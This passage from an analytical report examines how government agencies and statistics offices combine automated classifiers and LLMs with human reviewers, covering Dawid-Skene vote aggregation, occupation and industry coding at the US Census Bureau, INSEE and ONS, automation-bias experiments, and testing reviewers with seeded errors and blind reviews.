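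Beskorovainyi compared this method with a simple majority vote and with a statistical method called Dawid-Skene. Dawid-Skene starts with provisional answers, uses them to estimate how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake, and uses those error rates to improve the answers. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

The reviewers in the experiment were simulated. Each run had 1,500 items and 12 reviewers: five experts who were right 85 to 97 per cent of the time, five mediocre ones at 58 to 72 per cent, and two who were right half the time or less. Each item received three, five or seven votes, and Beskorovainyi repeated the experiment 60 times.

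The reliability weights hardly improved accuracy. They matched a simple majority vote with three votes per item and beat it by only about two percentage points with seven. Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote by six to seven points. The weights failed because any reviewer who agreed with the majority more than half the time eventually reached the maximum weight, so experts and mediocre reviewers had equal influence.

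The choice of method also affected the software trained on the answers. The table shows F1 scores for the most accurate type of model trained from scratch in the study. The F1 score combines the share of relevant products that a model finds with the share of its selections that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and the same model reached 0.997 when trained on error-free answers.

| Votes per item | Majority vote | Reliability weights | Dawid-Skene |
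|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| 7 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

Three votes combined by the Dawid-Skene method were slightly better than five combined by majority, and five combined by Dawid-Skene were better than seven combined by majority. An agency that switched from majority voting to Dawid-Skene could therefore cut the number of reviews by more than a quarter without losing accuracy. The gain was much smaller for a simpler model that used only single words.

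These figures are probably optimistic. The product names were artificial too, because a confidentiality agreement covers the real data behind the system. The simulated reviewers also made their mistakes independently, whereas real people tend to get the same difficult items wrong. When most reviewers are wrong about an item for the same reason, Dawid-Skene can't easily detect the error.

The weighted vote is easy to audit because it gives each reviewer a single score. Beskorovainyi writes that the system's operators adopted it for this reason. An agency that must account for its decisions might accept some loss of accuracy for easier auditing, but it should know that the weights do little to separate good reviewers from mediocre ones.

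The study also found a gap at an earlier step, where a list of key phrases determines which category a product might belong to before the model or any reviewer sees it. Depending on the category, the list missed 14 to 25 per cent of the products that should have been included. The missed products went into a register that staff could consult, but nothing in it went on to the next step. A referral threshold cannot help with cases that never get a confidence score, so an agency also has to check what its filters discard.

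### Checking themes instead of responses

The UK Department for Transport put its human checks at a different stage. It runs about 55 public consultations a year, some of which attract hundreds of thousands of responses. Its tool first uses LLMs to list the themes in the responses to each question. Officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list. The LLMs then label each response with themes from the list, and the tool keeps a label only if most of the LLMs assign it. Checking these individual results is optional for officials.

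The department had good reasons for this choice. If the list lacks a theme, the software cannot find that theme in any response, so one correction to the list can improve thousands of results, while a mistake about a single response changes one count by one. Exact counts also matter less in a consultation than in a survey, because respondents choose to take part and do not represent the public. In its own guidance, the department prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to percentages.

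Tests suggest that the list needs checking. On 11 questions that people had analysed separately, the tool found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75 per cent, with the share ranging from 57 to 85 per cent across questions. In live consultations, the first list contained 90 per cent of the themes that officials finally approved. That figure is less reliable because the officials started from the tool's list, and may have accepted themes they would not have thought of or missed ones it had left out.

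Evidence is mixed on how well the tool does the unchecked step, matching responses to themes. The LLMs' F1 score was 0.75 when they used themes that people had written. It was 0.93 when researchers corrected the tool's own results, though the same tendency to accept its answers may have raised that score. Overall, the tool agreed with human analysts about as often as they agreed with each other, but most of those analysts were crowd workers. The department's own researchers independently coded a sample of just 50 responses, all to one question, and agreed with each other more than the tool agreed with them.

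The arrangement saves a lot of work. Officials took an average of 160 minutes to review every 100 responses in the sample. The department estimates that the tool cuts the total cost of a medium-sized consultation by 50 to 70 per cent and has saved about 15,000 hours so far. In estimating the hours, the department assumed that staff would otherwise have analysed every response thoroughly. It acknowledges that the government sometimes analyses only some of the responses to very large consultations, so the real saving is probably smaller.

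For each theme, the tool reports the share of responses that mention it, with a range showing how much that share might vary with a different set of responses. The range does not account for the LLMs' mistakes, so a narrow range could give officials too much confidence in a figure that nobody has checked.

The department also had to decide how many responses officials should read. The recommended sample under its model is 120 for a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, if each theme appears in at least 5 per cent of responses. A random sample of that size has about a 0.2 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 120) of missing a theme that appears in 5 per cent of responses, and about a 3 per cent chance of missing at least one of 15 such themes.

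Rarer concerns are easier to miss. If 1 per cent of responses raise a point, the sample has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. The tool searches separately for rare points that could matter for policy, and officials review those it finds, but they have no list of the ones it overlooks. A consultation on driving test bookings drew an average of 25,600 responses per question, so about 250 people could have made the same point without any official reading it.

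## Automatic coding at national statistics offices

Several statistics offices have recently replaced hand-written rules with trained classifiers or LLMs. Their experience gives a good idea of how much work the software saves. It is harder to tell whether the software chooses the right codes, because trained people often disagree about which code is right.

### From a written answer to a published code

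The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks people to describe their jobs in their own words. For example, a woman might write that she works for a city hospital as a nurse and cares for patients. The bureau has to turn her answers into one of 271 industry codes and one of 570 occupation codes, according to Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the American Community Survey’s Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process*.

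Since late 2025, a model built on Llama, an LLM that Meta publishes openly, has read the answers first. According to *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026), the model converts the woman's answers into numbers that represent their meaning and uses them to calculate a probability for every industry code and every occupation code. It reads all her answers together, so "hospital" makes a healthcare occupation more likely and "nurse" makes a healthcare industry more likely. It can choose only from the bureau's lists, so it can't make up a code as a chatbot might.

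Suppose a woman tells the US Census Bureau that she works as a nurse at a hospital. The hospital is easy to classify, and the model might give its industry code a score of 0.99. But "nurse" could mean a registered nurse or a licensed practical nurse, who has less training, and the bureau has a separate code for each. If the model gives registered nurse a score of 0.70, that is below the referral threshold of 0.82, so a clerk at the bureau's National Processing Center assigns both the industry and occupation codes. The bureau then weights her record to represent other people and adds it to its published estimate for that occupation, but she never learns which code she got.

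Sending both codes to a clerk when only one is doubtful creates a lot of extra work. The bureau's previous software did this and, judging by the new figures, the bureau still appears to do so. The model is confident about the industry in 70 per cent of records and the occupation in 68 per cent, but about both in only 52 per cent. It is therefore confident about exactly one code in another 34 per cent, and a clerk assigns that code again. If the bureau kept the confident codes, clerks would assign 62 codes for every 100 records instead of 96. They would still read the same number of records, so the time saved would be smaller in percentage terms than the reduction in codes.

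### How the systems compare

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects about 300,000 written descriptions of work injuries and illnesses a year, and people used to code them all by hand. By 2019, trained software was assigning about 85 per cent of the primary codes, according to Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data*.

It is not clear how much BLS automates today. According to an undated Federal News Network report, the Department of Labor, which includes BLS, handles 97 per cent of injury reports automatically and flags 3 to 4 per cent for a person. But the report presents this as an example from OSHA, the department's workplace safety agency, so it may describe a different system.

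France's statistics office, INSEE, assigns each firm a code for its main activity based on a short description the firm provides. INSEE's old tool, Sicore, followed rules that experts wrote and maintained. When France rebuilt its company register and opened a one-stop shop for registering businesses, Sicore could code only 30 per cent of cases automatically, according to INSEE's *Classifying companies in France using machine learning* (2023).

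Since November 2022 INSEE has used a trained classifier called fastText. It breaks a description into words, short phrases and fragments of words, so it can cope with many spelling mistakes and with some descriptions it has never seen. *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census* (Leroy, Malherbe and colleagues) tested the same kind of model on job descriptions from the French census.

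The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had a tool that compared answers with a list of rules, which staff updated by hand. Expert coders dealt with the answers that didn't match, according to ONS Data Science Campus' *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*. In the office's newer tool, ClassifAI, a small language model finds the entries in the official classification closest in meaning to the answer, and an LLM picks a code from this shortlist. If no single code clearly fits, the LLM marks the answer as uncodable and suggests a follow-up question that would determine the code.

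The ONS Data Science Campus's *ClassifAI* presented this design as an experiment that was not ready for producing official statistics. ONS has since used ClassifAI to code occupations in its annual earnings survey. *How the ONS is improving its annual earnings survey* (McKeown, 2025) describes this as the first time the office had applied AI directly in a statistical process.

The table also includes tests by the European project AIML4OS, which tried its models on four international classifications covering occupations, education, household spending and economic activities.

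| System | Model | Share coded automatically | Accuracy | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, work injuries (2019) | Trained classifiers, later neural networks | About 85% of primary codes | Fewer errors than trained staff, according to BLS; no figure | Other codes, reviewing results, contacting firms |
| INSEE, business activities | fastText | 30% with the old tool; the new model proposes a code for every case | Nearly 80% correct | Cases with low confidence |
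| INSEE, census occupations (test) | fastText | Every answer before review | About 67% for employees, compared with codes settled by two or three people | Recoding the least certain answers |
| US Census Bureau, industry and occupation | Adapted Llama | 52% of records, up from 28% | About 6% errors at the chosen threshold | Both codes for the other records |
| ONS, ClassifAI | Search, then an LLM | No figure | Slightly closer to clerks' codes than an older method, in a first test on industries | Not stated |
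| AIML4OS (tests) | Phrase matching and neural networks | 13% to 38% | Correct code among the top five suggestions for 72% to 93% of the rest | Answers the software cannot code alone |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, partly because the share coded automatically depends on what people write. Sicore coded only 30 per cent of business activities, but it coded 88 per cent of occupations in the French census. To code those occupations, it used an index of about 100,000 job descriptions and a decision tree with more than 17,000 nodes.

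AIML4OS found a similar effect when it applied its occupation models to three surveys. The correct code was among the top five suggestions for 95 per cent of answers in an earnings survey but only 76 per cent in a labour force survey. Professional staff fill in the earnings survey, while members of the public answer the labour force survey and may not know the standard name for their job.

The amount of training data probably matters even more. AIML4OS got its worst results with NACE, the European classification of economic activities. The software could code only 13 per cent of descriptions automatically, compared with 38 per cent for occupations. It had about 13,000 training examples for 701 codes, an average of fewer than 20 per code, and many descriptions could fit several codes.

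INSEE uses a French version of the same classification, with 732 codes, but could train its model on about 10 million past cases. The correct code was among the model's top five suggestions 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for AIML4OS. The comparison is a little unfair to AIML4OS, which left out the easy descriptions that phrase matching had already coded. However, Sicore, the old tool, assigned some of the codes in INSEE's training data, so the new model may have learned some of Sicore's mistakes.

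### Accuracy when coders disagree

Offices usually test coding software by comparing its codes with those that people chose, but a single person's code can be unreliable, as INSEE's census project shows. In 2021, census staff had time to code about 120,000 answers using a new classification with 316 detailed occupations because the pandemic had postponed the census. Two people coded each answer independently. If they disagreed, a third person looked at both codes and decided.

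For employees' jobs, each coder's choice matched the final code only about 72 per cent of the time. The coders had a day and a half of training, but the average job description was 2.4 words long, and many lacked enough information to determine the code.

The coders probably agreed with each other less often than that. For every 100 answers, the first two coders made 200 choices, about 143 of which matched the final code. An answer they agreed on counts as two matches, and one they disagreed on counts as one at most, so they must have agreed on between 43 and 71 answers in every 100. Leroy and colleagues also note that the 72 per cent may be slightly too high, because INSEE treated the coders' shared answer as correct even when both had made the same mistake.

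A coding tool's "accuracy" is ambiguous when the test answers come from people who make mistakes. If an office tests a perfect tool against one person who is right 72 per cent of the time, the tool will seem only 72 per cent accurate, because each of the person's mistakes is counted as the tool's. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time would score about 65 per cent (0.90 × 0.72) if its mistakes were independent of the person's and the two never chose the same wrong code. A worse tool could score higher by repeating the person's habitual mistakes. This can easily happen when the office trains the tool on codes chosen by the same staff who later provide the test answers.

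INSEE's test was better because it compared both people and software with the final codes. On the employees' answers set aside for testing, the model was right 66 per cent of the time and individual coders 73 per cent. The model was wrong about a third of the time, but that was only somewhat worse than a trained person.

INSEE also estimated the effect of having people recode the answers the model was least certain about. It measured certainty by the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. If the nurse's answers got 0.70 for one code and 0.25 for another, the gap would be 0.45. When people recoded the least certain 40 per cent of answers, estimated accuracy rose from 67 to 74 per cent, slightly above the estimate for people coding everything. The gain was only seven correct codes for every 40 reviews, mainly because people also found these answers difficult.

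The US Census Bureau's figures look far better than the French ones. The bureau requires clerks to keep their error rate at or below 6 per cent, and it chose the threshold of 0.82 because the model's error rate is then also about 6 per cent. French and American coders are unlikely to differ this much, and some of the gap may come from how errors are measured. A supervisor who asks whether a code is acceptable will find fewer errors than a second coder who starts from the original answer. Beckhusen and colleagues don't explain which method the bureau uses.

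The same limit is harder for clerks to meet than for the software, because the model's 6 per cent presumably applies to answers it coded with high confidence, while the clerks get the difficult ones.

BLS's claim that its systems code more accurately than its staff also depends on which codes are treated as correct. Alex Measure, who led the work, told Nextgov that even the first trained systems were more accurate than trained people, and that the neural networks then made significantly fewer errors than either. To show this, BLS would have needed codes more reliable than its staff normally produced, such as codes settled by a panel of experts. Nextgov does not report how BLS made the comparison.

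In the first test of ClassifAI, ONS Data Science Campus reported a "marginal improvement" in agreement with clerks over logistic regression, an older statistical method. If clerks disagree with each other as often as INSEE's coders did, a small improvement could mean that the tool is more accurate or only that its mistakes are more like the clerks'. The test also left out answers that clerks could not code, so it does not show how well the tool recognises answers that are too vague to code.

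In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues tested an LLM that codes job descriptions for research on health at work. Like ClassifAI, their system searches a classification's published index and gives the most relevant entries to an LLM, so it does not need training on expert-coded answers. It chose the same detailed code as the experts for 42.6 per cent of 36,062 real job descriptions, while the experts agreed with each other on 51 to 56 per cent.

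The codes were only 42.6 per cent accurate, but the researchers wanted them in order to estimate what harmful substances or conditions people had worked with, and those estimates were right 90 to 99 per cent of the time. Confusing two kinds of welder doesn't affect the estimate if both breathe the same fumes. The estimates may also have been accurate partly because many jobs involve no exposure to a given hazard, so almost any office job code would give the right answer for an office worker. An agency should therefore test its codes in their planned use as well as compare them with other coders' work.

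The study also gives a reason to be careful with tools built by other organisations. Earlier automatic coders were 46 to 79 per cent accurate on data like their training data, but only 17 to 26 per cent accurate on data from elsewhere. INSEE had a milder version of this problem when it tried its census model on job descriptions from the labour force survey and got only around 50 per cent accuracy.

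### Errors that change published figures

Wrong codes that collect in one category can make it seem to grow when it has not. This probably happened in the 2024 American Community Survey. After a planned change in coding procedures, an unexpectedly large number of answers that should have been spread across several occupations ended up in a catch-all category for office workers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* warns users to be careful when comparing the 2024 estimate with earlier ones.

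The bureau trained its new model on answers that clerks coded in 2024, so the model may have learned to overuse the same category. Before deploying it, developers trained it further on selected cases from 2023 and on cases they considered problematic, which may have corrected any overuse. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) reports that Lynda Laughlin, who heads the bureau's work on industry and occupation statistics, has said agencies need to know where errors concentrate and how they affect published figures.

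In a similar failure in the UK, an error in occupation coding affected several of ONS's social surveys, and ONS had to revise data from its Labour Force Survey (ONS, *The revision of miscoded occupational data*). Comparing the number of people in each category with the previous year's figure is more likely to reveal this kind of error than checking individual answers.

### What the offices have saved

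Gerard reports that the US Census Bureau's new model has cut manual coding by about 500,000 cases a year. The bureau's other figures support this. The share of records needing a clerk fell by 24 percentage points, from 72 to 48 per cent. The survey produces somewhat more than 2 million records a year for coding, and 24 per cent of 2.1 million is about 500,000. But the figure is a projection from the model's first months, because the model had been running for only about half a year when Beckhusen and colleagues gave it.

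Automatic coding saves a lot of time. Langezaal and colleagues write that experts in health research code about 2,700 jobs a month. At that speed, 500,000 cases would take one person more than 15 years, although the bureau's clerks probably work faster.

Other costs will offset some of the saving. The new model takes around six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old software, and needs a cloud computing service. Beckhusen and colleagues also advise agencies to check whether a rise in referrals is undoing the savings. They still see a use for the old software and simple rules, which can handle some answers more cheaply than an LLM.

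An earlier test by the bureau produced similar numbers for a different measure. Zakrzeski and colleagues reported that the rate at which the software assigned the best code for both industry and occupation in 10,449 public records rose from 29 to 51 per cent. They used a different method, which searched the bureau's code lists for the closest meaning. The 28 and 52 per cent in the later presentation are the shares of records coded without a clerk, whether or not the codes were right.

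Andrew Banks, a senior data specialist at ONS, said the office's AI coding tool saved 350 hours a year on two surveys and raised the accuracy of industry coding from 71 to 80 per cent. These figures come from *AI zamiast ręcznej pracy. Brytyjski urząd liczy oszczędności w tysiącach godzin*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita that summarises a Financial Times report.

ONS's own accounts support the first figure better than the second. McKeown wrote that ClassifAI had saved "hundreds of hours" on the earnings survey, which is consistent with 350 hours on two surveys. Benford (2026) adds in *Firmer footing* that the tool halved the processing time for occupation coding. If these figures all refer to the same work, coding the two surveys used to take about 700 hours a year, which is less than half of one full-time job.

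McKeown also wrote that accuracy had improved, but gave no number and was describing occupations, not industries. The only published test on industries found the marginal improvement mentioned above. A later version of the tool could well have gained nine percentage points, but the 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing which answers ONS used and who decided the correct codes.

The time saved is tiny for an office with almost 6,000 employees, so the main reason to use ClassifAI would be better codes. By comparison, ONS expects to save up to 7,500 hours a year with a planned AI tool that reads shopping receipts from a survey of household spending.

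The French project shows how much work automatic coding can take before it saves any. Coding the 120,000 census answers took the equivalent of 55 full-time staff for three months, not counting the time spent training the coders and building their software. The US Census Bureau avoided much of this work because its clerks had already coded millions of answers as part of their normal jobs.

### Asking for more detail during the survey

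If an answer is too vague, neither a clerk nor a better model can recover the missing information, so someone has to ask the respondent. An interviewer can do this on the spot, but many surveys have moved online, and recontacting thousands of people later is impractical.

ONS is developing a tool for its new online labour force survey that asks respondents for missing detail during the survey. ONS's *Survey Assist* gives the example of someone who works in a school. The answer "school" does not match an industry code directly, as "primary school" would, so the tool uses ClassifAI to find candidate codes and an LLM to write follow-up questions to choose between them. The prototype asks one open question and one with set answers, then assigns the code without showing it to the respondent.

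According to Rzeczpospolita, a first test with 1,000 people produced a more detailed classification for 43 per cent of them and did not reduce the share who finished the survey. ONS wrote its own description before testing the tool, so that description contains no results to compare with these. A more detailed code can also be wrong, because if the LLM's list of options leaves out the right one, the respondent may pick the nearest.

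Clerks are checking the tool's codes during development. Once the tool is in regular use, ONS expects to have too many answers for clerks to review each code. The office plans to run the tool regularly on a fixed set of answers with known codes, and analysts will have to judge whether the overall statistics are plausible. ONS intends to make the new survey its main source of labour market figures in 2027, according to Benford, so any consistent error in the tool's codes could affect some of the country's most closely watched statistics.

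Researchers have built a similar system, SOCbot, which codes a job title during the interview and asks about tasks, industry or qualifications if the title is not enough. *SOCbot* (2026) reports that the system's codes are about as reliable as those of trained coders. This is encouraging, but INSEE's results suggest that the system may still leave many codes uncertain.

INSEE uses a simpler method, an online questionnaire that suggests entries from a list of about 5,800 job descriptions as people type. Each entry leads to a single code once the person has answered up to three other questions. In France's labour force survey, 80 per cent of respondents choose from the list. Leroy and colleagues assumed that online census respondents would choose from it at the same rate and that every choice would be correct. They estimated that the list and the model together would correctly code 88 per cent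 of employees' jobs, above the census team's target of 82 per cent.

The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, since the model alone was right only about two-thirds of the time. People can also choose the wrong entry from a list. For paper forms, which offer no suggestions, the estimate for employees was 76 per cent. The combination also fell short for the past jobs of retired and unemployed people, who use paper more often. It reached 82 per cent against a target of 91, even though these jobs needed only a broad category.

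### When the code belongs to a firm

ONS offers no way to appeal against a Survey Assist code. It argues that none is needed because the codes are used only for population statistics and do not affect the person who answered. That is reasonable for a survey, as long as nobody uses the codes for anything else.

INSEE's activity code, known as the APE code, stays attached to a named firm in a public register. INSEE assigns it for statistical purposes, but it also appears on employees' payslips, and employers and officials use it as a sign of which collective agreement sets the staff's minimum pay and conditions. A wrong code can therefore cause a firm practical trouble.

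INSEE found that most of its model's errors were between codes that are close in the classification. These errors disappear in any statistic that combines the two codes, but they can still affect the company being coded. For example, a company that loads and unloads ships should have the code 5224A, for cargo handling in harbours. If the software chooses the neighbouring code for cargo handling elsewhere, the mistake could start a dispute over which rules apply to the company's workers, because French ports have their own collective agreement.

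French law limits the damage a wrong code can do. Under the 2007 decree that approved the country's classification of activities, an APE code cannot create rights or obligations by itself. Other rules and contracts may refer to it as evidence, but the firm can show that its real activity is different. In a dispute over a collective agreement, a court looks at what the firm mainly does, whatever its code.

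A firm can also ask INSEE to correct the code. It sends a request describing its main activity, with supporting evidence such as its sales from each line of business. If the code was right but the firm has since changed what it does, the firm declares the change through the one-stop shop for business registration, and INSEE reviews the code. Unlike someone who answers a survey, a firm can see its code and so has a chance to spot a mistake. But the owner of a new business may not know what the code is for until an employee, an insurer or an official relies on it.

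The model's first choice is correct for nearly 80 per cent of firms, so about one in five would get a wrong code if INSEE accepted every first choice. Staff review can catch some of these errors, and INSEE reports that its confidence measure makes manual coding more efficient. INSEE could also show firms the model's top five suggestions when they register, since these include the correct code 94 per cent of the time. A firm knows its business better than a clerk reading a few words, but it might be tempted to choose the code with the most convenient consequences.

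## What human reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer's error rate depends partly on how the agency arranges her work. She usually sees the software's answer before she judges a case, which can help or mislead her. The rule for setting a referral threshold uses a fixed error rate, which would be right if she judged each case without knowing the software's answer.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that the model lacks and time to use it, as with New Zealand's reconviction scores. A caseworker can get some of that information by phoning a claimant to ask why a form is incomplete, but a clerk who sees the same three words that a classifier uses has very little of it.

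An official who has to clear 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Agreeing with the software takes seconds, while disagreeing may mean reading the whole file and writing a justification, so a heavy workload makes her more likely to agree.

The official reviewing a result also needs the authority to change it. If she needs a manager's approval, she can spot an error and still fail to correct it. Even with full authority, she may have good reason to keep quiet. She can blame the score if she follows it and it is wrong, but she alone is responsible if she overrides a correct one. If managers ask for reasons only when staff override the software, agreeing with it is safer for her even when she thinks it is probably wrong.

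A reviewer can also make results worse. Suppose the software is right in a share p of cases. She corrects a share c of its wrong results and spoils a share s of its right ones. The accuracy after her review is:

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × c

This is higher than p only if (1 − p) × c is greater than p × s, which means:

c / s > p / (1 − p)

If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong result as to make a right one wrong in order to improve accuracy. At 95 per cent, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. If an agency switches to a better model, the same staff working in the same way could therefore start to make results less accurate than the model's own.

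### Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output despite evidence that it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green describes two forms. People may follow the software's bad advice, or miss a problem because the software raised no alert. He cites studies in which the bias persisted even after researchers had trained people and told them to verify the system's output.

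Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI in government must take such biases seriously. They had already tested for them in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of teachers' performance together with evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who believed a human expert had.

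This is less reassuring than it seems, because the experiment compared deference to a computer with deference to an expert, and people may rely too much on both. A reviewer who accepts bad advice as readily from one as from the other will still let the software's errors through.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, and this again held whether the prediction came from software or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. This is a serious problem for agencies that rely on staff to catch biased results, because staff may reject the software's mistakes about some groups and accept them about others.

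The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities treated many families with a migrant background as likely fraudsters. The researchers suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also have been more careful in a survey than at work.

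In a larger study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either AI's recommendations.

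Accounts of the study differ on how much attention overseers paid to the AI. EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Commission, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas Gaudeul and colleagues reported that overseers followed it in 55 per cent of cases. Both could be true, because if each decision was a choice between two applicants, an overseer who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time.

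The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not nationality bias. The participants' preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. So the improvement came from changing the software, and the overseers did not make up for the discriminatory version's flaws.

### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations (a measure called Hedges' g) to compare tasks scored on different scales.

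People working with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the task was to choose between fixed options, as officials usually do, this gap was 0.27.

The most useful result for agencies concerns who is better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

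| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes, since accuracy rose by 17 of a possible 27 percentage points. In the hotel task, they must have changed at least 5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

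Agencies often buy software for tasks it does better than their staff. On this evidence, a final human check is most likely to reduce accuracy in those tasks. The check may still be worthwhile if the law requires it or the public won't accept a decision without it. In that case, the right comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone, and the people working with AI did better.

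The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and the tasks may not resemble government work. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, so the losses don't seem to come only from inexperienced volunteers. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference either. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain was too uncertain to count as evidence. An agency that sends only low-confidence cases to staff divides the work more like those three experiments than like the others.

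LLMs have made it easy to add a written analysis to every recommendation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested such analyses with people recruited online, who predicted whether defendants would reoffend or how much someone earned. A random forest made a recommendation for each case. Some participants also got an LLM's analysis of how each fact in the case related to the recommendation, either one fact at a time or all together.

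Neither version of the analysis significantly improved participants' decisions. When the researchers used a separate algorithm to choose which parts of the analysis to show, participants made better decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately. When GPT-4 made the predictions itself, it was right only 59 per cent of the time on income and 56 per cent on reoffending, below the random forest. An LLM can evidently write a readable analysis of a case it would judge badly. The participants earned $1.20 and a chance of a small bonus. Caseworkers have training and more at stake, so they might read the analysis more critically.

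### How often officials override a score

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to divide unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. According to GISWatch, staff interviewed each person at a computer and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The software put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in it.

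Staff at Polish job centres could change the profiles that the software produced, but they changed less than 1 per cent of them, according to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Yet staff apparently didn't think the software was nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

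The clerks may have accepted the algorithm's results anyway for several reasons. According to HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. The clerks were also short of time and worried about how their supervisors would react if a change proved wrong. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska) later questioned the algorithm's statistical basis, which the clerks had no means of checking.

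A high override rate can be just as misleading. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and that they often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. These judges are using their own judgment, but their changes may make the decisions less fair.

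### Testing reviewers with seeded errors and blind reviews

An agency that knows only its override rate cannot tell whether its model is good or its reviewers are passive. In the invented example below, staff in each of two offices change 1 per cent of 10,000 results. For simplicity, staff never change a correct result, and blind reviewers make no mistakes.

| | Good model, alert staff | Poor model, passive staff |
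|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the software | 105 | 1,000 |
| Results that staff correct | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left after review | 5 | 900 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 200 | 190 | 20 |
| Disagreements in 500 blind reviews | About 5 | About 50 |

Seeding errors means putting cases with known wrong results into the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 10 per cent of the seeded errors and have corrected 100 real ones, the software probably made about 1,000 errors, of which about 900 remain.

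The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, since an absurd result is easy to spot. They should also be rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. An agency can build the test from closed files, but it has to remove the false results before they reach a real person's record. Staff should know that the tests take place, but not which cases are tests. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, staff may start overriding results to look alert.

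In a blind review, an official decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers. This finds the kinds of error that occur in real cases, including ones nobody would have thought to plant in a test. But a disagreement doesn't show whether the software or the official was wrong, so the agency needs two people to review each case independently and a third to decide when they differ, as in INSEE's census project.

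Officials can also record a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. Green describes this as a promising way to improve how people use algorithms, and it gives the agency a blind review of every case. But it takes up much of the time the software was meant to save, so an agency might require it only for a random sample of cases.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of whether staff would catch a tool's errors. The county's screening tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and staff use its score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, the tool displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared them with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override required a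 supervisor's approval. The staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the model did not use.

None of these tests shows whether staff with the software do better than staff without it. An agency needs a trial to find out. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several designs. In the weakest, everyone decides each case first without the software and then with it, so any improvement may come from looking at the case twice. Researchers can instead choose at random which cases come with the software's advice, but an official who has learned from the software, or come to depend on it, may then judge the other cases differently too. Assigning some officials to work with the software throughout and others without it avoids this problem but requires more people.

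### Green's case against relying on oversight

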